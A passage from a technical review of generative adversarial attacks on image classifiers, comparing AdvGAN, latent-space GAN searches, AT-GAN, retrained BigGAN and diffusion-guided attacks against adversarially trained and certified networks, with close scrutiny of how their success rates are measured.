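| Wide ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 14.9% | 13.90% | 20.75% |

"Per-image optimisation", an attack by Carlini and Wagner, searches for a small perturbation separately for each image and takes many more steps than FGSM.

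Xiao and colleagues made all the adversarial examples against the undefended version of each network, then tested them on the adversarially trained version. The generator never received a gradient from the defended network. The paper calls this setting "semi-whitebox", which overstates the attacker's access, although Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that it is a weaker threat model in which the attacker does not know about the defence. By the usual definitions it is a transfer attack, with a surrogate that has the same architecture as the target.

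AdvGAN transferred best from an undefended network to a defended one in 14 of the 15 combinations of network and defence, the exception being FGSM's 9.0% on network B. These results give little indication of how well the defended networks would withstand a generator trained on them. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their own PGD-trained wide residual network directly, 20 steps of PGD made it mislabel 54.2% of the CIFAR-10 test images at the same budget, whereas AdvGAN's figure for a similar network is 20.75%.

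Oddly, the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 networks did worse than the others. AdvGAN fooled the ResNet on 29.47% of images after PGD training but on only 16.03% after FGSM training, and the other two attacks followed the same pattern. Mistakes on unaltered images are a likely cause. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network mislabelled 12.7% of unaltered photographs, compared with 4.8% for the ordinary network. If the success rates include images that the network would have got wrong anyway, they could make up more than half of the 20.75% success rate.

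### The direct test, and the MNIST challenge

One experiment in the AdvGAN paper did give the attacker real access to the target, a PGD-trained MNIST network that Mądry's group had published. The network's accuracy was 88.93% under AdvGAN, 91.69% under per-image optimisation, and 93.66% or 93.79% under PGD, depending on the loss function. The error rate was therefore about 11% under AdvGAN and 6% under PGD, so the generator appears clearly stronger than PGD.

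Much of AdvGAN's margin over PGD probably reflects a PGD attack with few steps and restarts. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, adding steps and restarts to PGD lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 89.3%. In the AdvGAN comparison, accuracy was close to 93.2% under PGD and close to 89.3% under AdvGAN.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran a public contest, *mnist challenge*, for which they released the training code and architecture of a PGD-trained network but kept its weights secret. Contestants submitted the 10,000 MNIST test images, altered by at most 0.3 per pixel, and the organisers reported how many the network still classified correctly. This black-box round closed in October 2017. AdvGAN still heads its list, having reduced the network's accuracy to 92.76%. A PGD attack on three adversarially trained copies of the network reduced it to 93.54%.

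The organisers then published the weights and opened a second list for white-box attacks, which took submissions until May 2022. AdvGAN is not on this list. The starting entries were 100-step PGD, which lowered the network's accuracy to 92.52%, and the same attack with 50 restarts, which lowered it to 89.62%. Twelve submitted attacks did better, lowering accuracy to between 88.00% and 88.85%. The best was the Guided Local Attack of August 2021. The gradient-free Square Attack lowered accuracy to 88.25%.

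More than three years of submissions therefore lowered the accuracy only 1.62 points below what PGD with restarts had achieved at the start. The most likely reason such different search methods ended up so close together is that few adversarial examples within the budget remain to be found. AdvGAN's 88.93% would place it just behind the twelve submissions and just ahead of PGD with 50 restarts. This ranking is approximate because the secret network and the public one that AdvGAN attacked come from separate training runs.

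### Why the budget leaves little to gain

If every output of a generator stays within the budget, then for any such generator, however its designers trained it,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[J(\theta,\, x + G(x),\, y)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The perturbation $G(x)$ is one of the candidates over which the right-hand side takes its maximum, so its loss cannot exceed that maximum, which is what adversarial training minimises. A bounded generator can therefore only find adversarial examples that already exist, in the same region the defender searched throughout training.

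Attacks can still succeed against an adversarially trained classifier. Adversarial training uses PGD to approximate the maximum loss, so it can miss some harmful perturbations, and it minimises the loss on training images, while the attacker perturbs other images. A generator may also beat a single PGD run because its weights combine gradients from thousands of images, while PGD starts afresh on each image. That could explain AdvGAN's lead in the direct test. But running PGD again from other starting points can also find perturbations that a single run misses.

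A trained generator is at a disadvantage to PGD because it computes no gradients for the image being attacked, while PGD computes a new one at every step. The generator has to predict the result of such a search in one pass, using the same weights for every image.

All of this depends on the generator staying within the budget, because the classifier's accuracy falls quickly beyond it. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a network trained at a budget of 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing, kept 72.98% accuracy under PGD at 0.1 but only 8.35% at 0.2. A generator with a loosely enforced size limit could therefore seem to defeat adversarial training only because it made larger changes than the defender trained for.

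### Speed

The advantage of a bounded generator is speed. Xiao and colleagues reported that AdvGAN needed less than 0.01 seconds to alter 1,000 images, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM and more than three hours for per-image optimisation. In *CAG*, Phan, Xie and colleagues (2020) compared their generator with PGD on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier. The generator altered 10,000 images in 1.44 seconds and succeeded on 97.29% of them, while PGD took almost 13 minutes and succeeded on 99.56%. Their generator also takes the target label as an input, so one network covers every label, whereas earlier generators needed one network per label.

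These times exclude training the generator. Phan and colleagues trained theirs for 500 passes through the dataset. With 50,000 training images, that took 25 million gradients through the classifier, enough to run their 50-step PGD on half a million images. The generator saves computation overall only for someone who wants more adversarial examples than that, though it also helps someone who needs each one immediately.

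*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) uses a much simpler predictor, with the same tradeoff. It replaces FGSM's gradient computation with a linear estimate based on the classifier's internal signals. The number of successful attacks per second rose by 532%, but a smaller share of the attacks succeeded.

### Later generators

Recent work tests bounded generators mostly by transfer, so it doesn't repeat the direct test on MNIST. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PAR-AdvGAN*, turned AdvGAN into a search of several steps. They had found that the perturbation grows rapidly when one applies AdvGAN's generator repeatedly, because it treats each altered image as if it were a new original. Their generator therefore receives both the current image and the original:

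$$x_t = \text{clip}\big(x_{t-1} + G(x_{t-1}, x_0)\big)$$

Two extra penalties keep each step small and the result close to $x_0$. The attack still ran at 335.5 images per second on Inception-v3, compared with 176.5 for FGSM and 5.5 for PGD.

PAR-AdvGAN's targets included three ImageNet classifiers with ensemble adversarial training. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, it fooled them on 63.8%, 69.4% and 46.5% of images, compared with 14.4%, 13.1% and 7.7% for PGD with changes of similar overall size. This doesn't show that generators defeat PGD training, since none of the three classifiers had it. PGD is also a weak baseline for transfer, because it fits its perturbation closely to the surrogate. With Inception-ResNet-v2 as the surrogate, however, TI-FGSM, a gradient attack that blurs the gradient before each step, had a higher success rate than PAR-AdvGAN on all three classifiers.

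The generators' advantage over gradient-based attacks disappeared against the adversarially trained network in a large benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. The perturbation budget was 16/255, four times the usual one for ImageNet. Four bounded generators, including GE-AdvGAN, which is based on AdvGAN, fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on 68.1% to 99.6% of images, but fooled the adversarially trained network on only 38.4% to 42.1%. FGSM, which uses no generator, fooled the adversarially trained network on 40.0% of images, and its multi-step version did so on 39.7%.

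Even these figures probably overstate the attacks' success. The benchmark counts every misclassified image as a success, including those that the network would have mislabelled without an attack. Multi-step FGSM fooled an undefended vision transformer on only 7.5% of images, so the same perturbations are unlikely to have fooled a robust network five times as often. Most of the 40% is probably the robust network's ordinary error rate.

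*RobustBlack* (2024) reports far lower success rates against a robust ResNet-50, roughly 1% to 3.6% across eleven black-box attacks. TREMBA, which combines a trained generator with queries to the target, had the highest rate at 3.56%, but an attack without a generator reached 2.83%. In the 2026 benchmark, DRA stood out against the adversarially trained network, fooling it on 70.8% of images. DRA also has no generator, and instead retrains the surrogate so that its gradients better match the distribution of real images.

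## GANs that produce whole misclassified images

A generator that outputs a whole picture has no original image to stay close to, so its pictures can fall outside the small regions that adversarial training protects. An attacker can search an unchanged generator's latent codes for images that the classifier gets wrong, or retrain the generator so that almost any code gives such an image. Searching takes minutes per thousand images, while a retrained generator produces them almost instantly. Papers from 2018 to 2020 reported success rates of 80% or more for both approaches against networks that withstood most small perturbations. However, the rates don't all measure the same thing, and only some of the experimenters asked people what the images showed.

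### Searching the latent codes of a fixed generator

Song and colleagues trained an AC-GAN in the ordinary way, without reference to any target, and then kept its weights fixed. To attack a classifier $f$, they choose an intended label $y$, say "8", and a wrong label $t$, say "3". They draw a random code $z^0$ and adjust it step by step, following the gradient of a loss with three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_0 + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_1 + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_2$$

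The first term rewards misclassification:

$$\mathcal{L}_0 = -\log p_f(t \mid G(z, y))$$

Here $p_f(t \mid G(z,y))$ is the target classifier's confidence in the wrong label $t$. If $t$ is "3" and the classifier gives it a confidence of 1%, the loss term $-\log p_f(t \mid G(z,y))$ is 4.6. At 90% confidence, it is 0.1. The attack is white-box because computing the gradient of this term requires backpropagating through the classifier to the pixels, then through the generator to the code.

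The next term keeps the code near its starting point:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\{|z_i - z^0_i| - r,\; 0\}$$

The code consists of $m$ numbers, each drawn at random with a standard deviation of 1. The search can move each number by up to $r$ without penalty. The MNIST attacks use $r = 0.1$, so moving a number from 0.50 to 0.58 adds nothing to the sum, while moving it to 0.80 adds 0.2. This penalty keeps the search from returning the same picture every time, though the search can still move a number further if that lowers the other terms enough.

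The last term uses the AC-GAN's own auxiliary classifier, whose confidence is $p_c$:

$$\mathcal{L}_2 = -\log p_c(y \mid G(z, y))$$

The auxiliary classifier's loss term is small when that classifier still recognises an 8. Song and colleagues hoped that this classifier would make different mistakes from the target, so that a picture that fooled only the target would probably still look like an 8 to people. If the two classifiers made the same mistakes, the term would work against the attack by penalising the pictures that fool the target.

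On MNIST, they turned this term off by setting its weight, $\lambda_2$, to zero for both the adversarially trained network and the certified ones. The loss then didn't penalise pictures that no longer showed the intended digit. Whether a picture still showed that digit depended only on the generator, which received the label $y$ as an input and started from a code that would normally give a recognisable digit. On SVHN (photographs of house numbers from Google Street View) and CelebA (photographs of celebrities), they gave the term a weight of 100.

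After a fixed number of steps, 500 for the adversarially trained MNIST network, the program checks whether the classifier outputs "3". If it does, the program keeps the image. Otherwise it starts again from a new random code, repeating until a search succeeds. An untargeted attack changes only the first term, which then rewards confidence in whichever wrong label is currently the most likely.

Song and colleagues also tested a version that adds a small perturbation to the generated picture:

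$$G(z, y) + \epsilon \tanh(\tau)$$

The vector $\tau$ has one entry for each pixel value, and the search adjusts it together with the code $z$. Since $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1, no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$. This noise-augmented attack combines a search for an unusual picture with a conventional perturbation of that picture. The conventional attack is a special case. If the generator could only return existing test images, and the code were fixed to select one of them, the search could adjust only $\tau$, which would be close to PGD.

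### Two factors behind a success rate

A generated image is an adversarial example only if the classifier gives it a label other than $y$ and people still assign it to $y$. The share of a generator's images that meet both conditions is a product:

$$\Pr[f(x) \ne y \text{ and } o(x) = y] \;=\; \Pr[f(x) \ne y] \times \Pr[o(x) = y \mid f(x) \ne y]$$

Suppose a generator makes 1,000 images and the classifier mislabels 900 of them. For 720 of those 900, the label a person would give, $o(x)$, is the intended label. The misclassification rate is then 90%, human agreement among the misclassified images is 80%, and 72% of all the images are real adversarial examples. Researchers have published both misclassification rates and human agreement rates under the name "success rate".

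Song and colleagues report how often people agree with an image's intended label, rather than how often the images fool the target, because their program restarts until every image in the pool does so. Failed searches make the attack take longer but don't lower the reported rate, so an attack that needed fifty restarts per image could score the same as one that needed none.

This measure is reasonable for an attacker who has time to discard failures and submit only the images that work. A defender can't use it to estimate how common such images are, and comparing it with PGD is awkward because a PGD attack has to succeed on the particular test image it starts from.

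### Results against PGD-trained networks

Song and colleagues attacked three PGD-trained networks. They used Mądry and colleagues' published MNIST network and trained two residual networks themselves, one to read SVHN digits and one to classify CelebA faces as female or male. They made 100 images for each pair of intended and wrong labels.

| PGD-trained network | Accuracy on unaltered images | PGD success | Latent search | Latent search with added noise |
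|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues' network | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN, residual network | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CelebA, residual network | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The PGD figure for MNIST is the best result published at the time. For the other two networks, Song and colleagues ran 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.03. They warned that the PGD column is not directly comparable with theirs, because the PGD attacks were untargeted and limited to small perturbations. They included it to show that the networks had some robustness.

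An untargeted attack is easier, which favours PGD, but the budget restricts PGD far more than anything restricts the latent search. The percentages also can't be divided to show that the latent search is eight times as effective, because 10.4% is the share of test images that the network got wrong, while 85.2% is the share of already misclassified pictures that people recognised. The MNIST row shows that thousands of recognisable digits exist that a well-trained robust network mislabels, and that an attacker with the network's gradients can find them for any combination of digit and wrong label.

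The SVHN row is weaker evidence because the network was not very robust. PGD fooled it on 59.9% of images. Song and colleagues had trained it with perturbation budgets drawn at random between 0 and 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, with small budgets more likely than large ones. Many training images therefore had smaller perturbations than the test's 0.03, which is about 8 on that scale. The CelebA network was more robust to PGD, but its task has only two labels.

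Adding noise made almost no difference on MNIST, raised the success rate by 7.4 points on SVHN, and lowered it by 4.4 points on CelebA. Every image in the pool fools the classifier with or without noise, so these changes can only reflect what people saw. The success rate plausibly rose on SVHN because small perturbations alone often fooled that network, so the search could leave the digit itself closer to normal and rely on the noise to fool the classifier. On MNIST, the network had been trained to resist perturbations of exactly the size allowed, 0.3, so the attack still depended mostly on the code.

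### Results against certified networks

The contrast with small perturbations is sharper for certified networks, because a proof, rather than a PGD test, limits how often those perturbations can succeed. Song and colleagues attacked two certified networks on MNIST, one by Raghunathan and colleagues and one by Kolter and Wong. Perturbations within a budget of 0.1 can fool the first on at most 35.0% of test images and the second on at most 5.8%.

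This attack was untargeted and used no noise. People labelled 10,000 misclassified images per network, 1,000 for each digit. They assigned 86.6% to the intended digit for Raghunathan and colleagues' network and 88.8% for Kolter and Wong's. The proofs for both networks remain valid because they do not cover such images.

People agreed with the intended label far less often than average for images meant to show a 1, at 48.3% on one network and 57.3% on the other. For every other digit, the figure was above 80%. A 1 is little more than a single stroke, so a change large enough to alter the classifier's answer may usually turn the picture into something else. About half of the "successes" for this digit were pictures that people did not read as a 1, and an automatic count against the intended label would have included them all.

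An attacker could also get around a certificate for perturbations up to 0.1 by using a larger perturbation budget. To compare this approach with their GAN attack, Song and colleagues raised PGD's budget until it succeeded about as often. With 100 steps, PGD needed a budget of 0.31 to fool Raghunathan and colleagues' network on 86.0% of images, and 0.2 to fool Kolter and Wong's on 83.5%. They then showed people one adversarial image next to one real image and asked which was artificial. For the two networks respectively, people identified the PGD images 92.9% and 87.6% of the time, and the generated images 76.8% and 78.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the generated digits were harder to spot than the PGD images, but people still identified most of them.

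A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Song and colleagues objected to this comparison. Any speckling is easy to notice on the plain background of MNIST images, but the speckled images still look like handwritten digits. The reviewer also thought that some of the generated digits looked distorted. The objection is fair, because people can notice that an image has been tampered with and still be able to read it. The experiment supports the narrower claim that generated digits attract less suspicion than heavily perturbed ones.

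Another reviewer called the results on certified and adversarially trained networks "somewhat misleading", because those networks were designed to resist only small perturbations. The published paper acknowledges that its attack does not break the certified defence, because the threat model is different. The results therefore don't contradict what the defences claimed, but they still matter to anyone deploying a classifier, because an attacker need not start from a test image. The same reviewer pointed out that all the datasets were small and simple, and that it was unknown whether the method would work on a dataset like ImageNet, where GANs had more difficulty producing good images.

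### AT-GAN: retraining the generator

Searching for each image separately is slow. AT-GAN, by Wang and colleagues, instead trains the generator to produce misclassified images directly, much as AdvGAN trains one to produce perturbations.

In the first stage, the ordinary GAN training, the generator's loss is

$$L_G = \mathbb{E}_z\big[H(C(G(z,y)),\, y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_z\big[D(G(z,y))\big]$$

where $H$ is the usual classification loss and $C$ is the auxiliary classifier. The discriminator $D$ outputs a score that is higher for more realistic images, rather than a probability. The loss is low when the auxiliary classifier recognises the intended label and the discriminator gives a high score. The target classifier plays no part yet, and any other method of training a good generator would do.

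The second stage starts with two identical copies of this generator. One, $G_{\text{orig}}$, stays fixed as a reference. The other, $G_{\text{att}}$, learns to fool the target classifier $f$, which also stays fixed. Both copies receive the same code and label, and the training minimises

$$L = \alpha L_a + \beta L_d$$

The attack loss $L_a$ measures how far the classifier is from giving the wrong label $t$:

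$$L_a = \mathbb{E}_z\big[H(f(G_{\text{att}}(z,y)),\, t)\big]$$

The distance loss $L_d$ measures how far the new picture is from the one the generator used to make:

$$L_d = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\|G_{\text{orig}}(z,y) + \rho - G_{\text{att}}(z,y)\|_2\big]$$

The term $\rho$ is a small amount of random noise, limited both in the number of pixels it affects and in its size at each pixel.

Suppose the label is "7". At the start of the second stage, both copies produce the same image of a seven, and the classifier labels it correctly. The distance loss is then close to zero and the attack loss is high, so the first updates change the weights of $G_{\text{att}}$ to lower the classifier's confidence in "7". As the image moves away from the original, the distance loss grows and limits further change. Training settles where the two losses balance. This stage has no discriminator, so the images stay realistic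 only because they stay close to images that were already realistic.

The balance depends on the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Wang and colleagues note that a very large $\beta$ makes the objective similar to that of a small-perturbation attack. With a small $\beta$, the generator can change the picture freely, even into a different digit. The weights therefore matter when interpreting the results, because they can be set to raise the misclassification rate at the expense of the intended label.

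### AT-GAN's white-box results

Wang and colleagues tested four networks on MNIST and the same four designs on Fashion-MNIST, the set of small clothing images. For CelebA they used three networks, again to classify faces as female or male. They also reran the latent search on each of them. These are the results after PGD training, from the 2020 revision of the paper:

| Dataset | Network | PGD | Latent search | AT-GAN |
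|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | A | 5.9% | 84.6% | 91.4% |
| MNIST | B | 36.2% | 80.7% | 95.6% |
| MNIST | C | 9.6% | 87.8% | 90.0% |
| MNIST | D | 81.1% | 44.5% | 99.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | A | 30.2% | 82.1% | 93.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | B | 34.7% | 80.0% | 91.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | C | 28.8% | 83.2% | 91.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | D | 30.2% | 84.6% | 93.1% |
| CelebA | CNN | 11.4% | 89.8% | 99.6% |
| CelebA | VGG | 10.7% | 81.6% | 97.8% |
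| CelebA | ResNet | 10.5% | 90.6% | 98.5% |

Some of these networks were barely robust. PGD fooled network D on 81.1% of MNIST images even after PGD training, and AT-GAN's highest MNIST success rate, 99.7%, was against this network. Networks A and C are better tests of AT-GAN because PGD fooled them on less than 10% of images. AT-GAN's success rates against them were still 91.4% and 90.0%.

Comparing each attack's success rate before and after adversarial training is more informative than comparing raw scores between attacks, because it avoids the mismatch between definitions. On network A, PGD training reduced PGD's success rate from 100% to 5.9%, but AT-GAN's only from 98.7% to 91.4%. AT-GAN's success rate fell by about 3 to 7 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST and rose slightly on CelebA. On MNIST, FGSM and ensemble training affected AT-GAN even less, and it fooled the resulting networks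 on at least 95.8% of images.

All of AT-GAN's figures are misclassification rates, which count an image as a success when the classifier's label differs from the intended label, whatever a person would see in it. This is a serious weakness on CelebA. A generator that drew a man when given the label "female" and a woman when given "male" would score close to 100% against a perfect classifier without producing any adversarial examples. AT-GAN's distance loss makes a complete swap unlikely because it would require a large change to every face. But shifting a face partway toward the other label is easier, and the score does not distinguish that from a real mistake by the classifier.

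Fashion-MNIST has a similar problem on a smaller scale. The PGD-trained networks mislabelled about 10% of its unaltered images. Song and colleagues had avoided the dataset because they thought its labels were more ambiguous to human annotators than labels for digits or gender.

The probable size of AT-GAN's changes is another reason to suspect that some of the intended labels were lost. Network A resisted PGD on 94.1% of test images. It would probably have resisted most of AT-GAN's images too if the ordinary digits had resembled test images and the changes to them had stayed within PGD's budget. The changes were therefore probably larger than that budget on many images. The distance loss permits this, because it limits the $\ell_2$ distance only softly and allows large changes to a few pixels. Such changes can leave a digit readable, but they can also close the top of a 4 and make it look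 like a 9.

In the 2020 revision, Wang and colleagues assessed realism using sample images and a plot rather than human labels. They outlined in red the sample images they considered unrealistic, including some from AT-GAN. The plot uses t-SNE, a method that arranges images on a plane so that similar ones lie close together. AT-GAN's images formed separate clusters by class, much as real test images did, while the classes were mixed together in the other attacks' images. This suggests that most of AT-GAN's images still resemble their intended class, but it doesn't provide a percentage for correcting the table.

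### A partial replication, and the cost of each image

The latent-search column above is the closest thing to an independent replication of Song and colleagues' attack. Its rates of 84.6%, 80.7% and 87.8% on networks A, B and C are probably close to the original 85.2% on Mądry and colleagues' network only by coincidence, because the original figure is human agreement among misclassified images, whereas the rerun involved no human labels. Wang and colleagues presumably limited the number of search attempts, since the misclassification rate would have been 100% if the search could restart without limit, as it does in the original program.

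If its result is read as a misclassification rate, the rerun supplies the factor that Song and colleagues left out, though only for other networks and with an unknown limit on attempts. It also indicates that PGD training did not protect networks A to C against the search, since the success rate was 2.6 to 13.6 percentage points higher after PGD training than after ordinary training. On network D, the rate fell from 67.7% with ordinary training to 44.5% with PGD training, although PGD attacks fooled this network more easily than the others.

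Wang and colleagues also measured how long each attack took to make 1,000 adversarial examples for network A on MNIST. AT-GAN took 0.2 seconds, FGSM 0.3 seconds, PGD 1.8 seconds and the latent search at least 2.5 minutes. The latent search is slow because each image takes hundreds of gradient steps through both the generator and the classifier, and sometimes several restarts, while AT-GAN takes one pass through the generator. Like AdvGAN's time, AT-GAN's excludes training, which the attacker has to repeat for each new target.

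### Keeping the discriminator during the attack

Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, retrained a generator independently of AT-GAN and by a different method. They kept the discriminator in the training and required the images to look real, but not to resemble the generator's earlier output. They criticised AT-GAN's distance loss because it keeps each image close to the generator's earlier one, which restricts the search for new images, yet doesn't guarantee that the change stays within any budget. They also criticised the AT-GAN paper for lacking a human check, which its later revision did not add.

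Their generator has an ordinary GAN loss, $l_{\text{real}}$, plus an attack loss. Like AdvGAN's, the attack loss is a difference between scores. For an untargeted attack, it is the score for the intended label minus the highest score for any other label:

$$l_{\text{att}} = f(x)_y - \max_{c \ne y} f(x)_c$$

Unlike AdvGAN's, it does not stop at zero but becomes negative once another label wins.

Simply adding the two losses did not work. Dunn and colleagues measured why by computing the cosine of the angle between the two gradients at each training step:

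$$\cos\phi = \frac{\nabla l_{\text{real}} \cdot \nabla l_{\text{att}}}{\|\nabla l_{\text{real}}\| \, \|\nabla l_{\text{att}}\|}$$

A cosine of 1 means that the same change to the weights improves both realism and misclassification, while −1 means that every small step that improves one makes the other worse. Two random directions in a space with so many dimensions would almost always have a cosine within 0.001 of zero. When the generator started from random weights, the cosine drifted toward −1 as training went on, which put the two aims in nearly direct conflict.

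Dunn and colleagues used three remedies. First, they trained the GAN with the ordinary loss alone and added the attack only afterwards. Images that fool a classifier exist almost everywhere in the space of possible images, including among patches of noise, so a randomly initialized generator can find them long before it learns to produce realistic images. A generator that already produces realistic images can search among them for misclassified ones. The gradients conflicted much less after this pretraining.

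They also replaced the sum of the losses with a product:

$$l = s(l_{\text{real}}) \cdot s(l_{\text{att}}), \qquad s(u) = \begin{cases} 1 + e^{u} & u \le 0 \\ 2 + u & u > 0 \end{cases}$$

The function $s$ rises in a straight line for positive values and flattens out toward 1 for negative ones. When the classifier still gets an image right by 3 points, the slope of $s$ is 1, so the attack loss has its full effect on the weights. Once the classifier is wrong by 3 points, the slope is only 0.05, and making it more wrong brings almost no reward. With a plain sum, the generator would keep trying just as hard to increase the error. Because $s$ never falls below 1, badly fooling the classifier also cannot reduce the product to zero and remove the pressure for realism.

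Even so, the share of misclassified images tended to rise to almost 100% while the images became visibly unrealistic. The last remedy was to use the combined loss on a random subset of the training steps, one in ten for the main MNIST experiments, and the ordinary GAN loss on the rest. Using the combined loss more often produces more misclassified images but makes them less realistic. AT-GAN controls the same tradeoff through $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but here the discriminator pulls the images toward real digits in general instead of toward one particular image generated earlier.

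### Human-checked results on MNIST

Dunn and colleagues mainly attacked a certified MNIST network by Wong and Kolter. Its proof covers 94.2% of test images at a budget of 0.1, the same figures as for the stronger of the two certified networks that Song and colleagues attacked. Dunn and colleagues kept only generated images that the classifier mislabelled as desired, and asked crowd workers what each image showed. For the untargeted attack, the workers agreed with the intended label on 80% of the images. This is roughly comparable to Song and colleagues' 88.8%, because both figures measure human agreement among images that already fool the classifier, though the labelling procedures differed.

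Against a small network with no defence, agreement was 90%, 10 points higher than against the certified network. The generator could fool both networks, but to fool the certified one it more often had to produce an image that people no longer read as the intended digit. This suggests that robustness to small changes may give some protection against this kind of attack. The inference is tentative, because the experiment included only one network of each kind and the two also differed in architecture.

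Dunn and colleagues ran the same test on a GAN that they had not retrained. It produced far fewer images that the certified network mislabelled, and people agreed with the intended label on only 66% of those. Retraining the GAN to attack the classifier thus increased agreement with people. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an ordinary generator makes 1,000 digits, of which 10 are bad drawings that show the wrong digit, and the classifier mislabels 20 of the good ones. The classifier's label differs from the intended one on all 30 images, and people agree with the intended label on 20, or 67%. If retraining raises the number of misclassified good drawings to 400 and bad ones to 100, agreement rises to 80%, even though the generator now draws ten times as many bad digits.

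The same arithmetic applies to any count of images that the classifier doesn't give the intended label. Even without an attack, the count will include some images where the generator drew the wrong class and the classifier labeled it correctly.

Retraining the GAN did little to reduce the realism of its MNIST images. Dunn and colleagues asked people to pick out the one generated image among ten, a test in which people would miss a perfect generator's image 90% of the time. They missed images from the original GAN 53% of the time, compared with 50% for the GAN retrained against the certified network and 60% for the GAN retrained against the ordinary network. The original GAN's images were already well short of convincing, so retraining had less realism to remove.

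They also checked that the generator was not copying training images. They picked ten generated digits that looked similar to the training set and found that the nearest training image differed by about 0.84 in at least one pixel, far more than the certified budget of 0.1. This rules out copying but shows little else, because two ordinary handwritten digits also differ by nearly the full range in some pixel if a stroke in one is slightly to the left of the same stroke in the other.

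The attack did not succeed for every pair of labels. For each pair, the program generated images until it had 200 successes or 100 seconds had passed. It found no image with the intended label "0" that the classifier labelled "1". Dunn and colleagues report that a similar method by Sharif and colleagues (2019) did much worse. Its success rate on MNIST was 8.34% against a network that had been state of the art in 2017, and filtering out digits that people would probably not have understood reduced this to 0.83%. If those percentages refer to all generated images, they cannot be compared directly with the 80%, which excludes every image that failed to fool the classifier.

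Dunn and colleagues say their method is 400 to 2,000 times faster than the latent search. They seem to have calculated this by counting network passes. The search needs 100 to 500 steps per image, each with a forward and a backward pass through two networks, while a retrained generator needs a single forward pass. AT-GAN also needs only one pass, and in Wang and colleagues' timings it was at least 750 times faster than the search, which is within that range.

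### A first test on ImageNet

In the same work, Dunn and colleagues partly answered the reviewer's doubt about larger images. They took BigGAN, then the leading generator for ImageNet, with its developers' pretrained weights, and retrained it against ResNet-152, an ordinary classifier without adversarial training. In an untargeted attack, the classifier mislabeled more than 99% of the images after fewer than 40 training steps, compared with about 100,000 steps to train BigGAN from scratch. Targeted attacks were harder. After roughly 100 steps, the classifier gave a little over 10% of the images the chosen wrong label, such as "tabby cat" or "church".

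These are only misclassification rates, because Dunn and colleagues did not ask people to label the ImageNet pictures. Many of the pictures had probably deteriorated, since BigGAN's Inception Score typically fell from 70 to 12 during retraining. The score is high when a standard classifier labels each picture with confidence and the pictures together cover many classes. A score of 12 matches the best GANs of mid-2017, whose ImageNet pictures were often hard to recognise.

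The drop in score may somewhat exaggerate the damage, because the score relies on a neural network, and images made to fool ResNet-152 could also fool that network while still looking acceptable to a person. Dunn and colleagues didn't test this. They suspected that much longer retraining would let the discriminator restore part of the lost quality, but this would require more computation than the quick attack.

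## Diffusion models steered toward misclassified images

When Dunn and colleagues retrained BigGAN to fool an ImageNet classifier, its images deteriorated within a few dozen training steps. Diffusion models produce better images and build them gradually, so an attacker can make many small changes along the way without retraining anything. Some attacks add the target classifier's gradient at each denoising step. Others convert a real photograph into the diffusion model's latent code, alter the code and regenerate the photograph. Both kinds fool undefended ImageNet classifiers most of the time. There is much less white-box evidence on PGD-trained classifiers. It comes from edited photographs and does not show that diffusion attacks do better than older attacks that search over pixels.

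### One guided step

Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023) argue in *AdvDiff* that GANs are a poor basis for this kind of attack. A GAN's generator is trained only on random latent codes. If an attacker moves a code along a classifier's gradient, it may end up unlike any the generator was trained on. The image may then be distorted, or may show the target class instead of the intended one. AdvDiff instead spreads these gradient adjustments over the many steps of a diffusion model.

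Each step starts as it would without an attack. The diffusion model estimates the noise in the unfinished picture $x_t$ twice, once given the intended label $y$ and once without it, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde n = (1 + w)\,\hat n(x_t, y) - w\,\hat n(x_t)$$

A larger $w$ makes the picture show $y$ more plainly. The program removes part of the estimated noise and adds a little fresh noise with standard deviation $\sigma_t$, which gives $x_{t-1}$. AdvDiff then moves the result toward a wrong label, written $y_a$ here because $t$ counts the steps:

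$$x^*_{t-1} = x_{t-1} + s\,\sigma_t^2\,\nabla_{x_{t-1}} \log p_f(y_a \mid x_{t-1})$$

Here $p_f$ is the target classifier's confidence and $s$ is the guidance strength. If $\sigma_t$ is 0.1, $s$ is 0.3 and the gradient at one pixel is 5, the guidance moves that pixel by 0.015, far less than the random noise does in the same step. But the guidance keeps pushing toward $y_a$, while the noise changes direction each time.

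The factor $\sigma_t^2$ comes from probability theory. An ordinary step draws $x_{t-1}$ from a bell-shaped distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$. The attacker wants to favour the draws to which the classifier gives label $y_a$, so the attack multiplies the distribution by the classifier's confidence raised to the power $s$. Over a short distance, the logarithm of that confidence is close to a straight line with slope $g$, and the product is another bell:

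$$-\frac{\|x-\mu\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + s\,g\cdot(x-\mu) \;=\; -\frac{\|x-(\mu+s\,\sigma_t^2 g)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + \text{constant}$$

Its width is unchanged, and its centre has moved by the guidance term, $s\,\sigma_t^2 g$. With $s$ near zero, the model draws ordinary pictures of $y$, most of which the classifier labels correctly. As $s$ grows, the classifier has more influence on the picture relative to what the diffusion model has learned about how $y$ looks. The straight-line approximation also gets worse, because the steps are longer.

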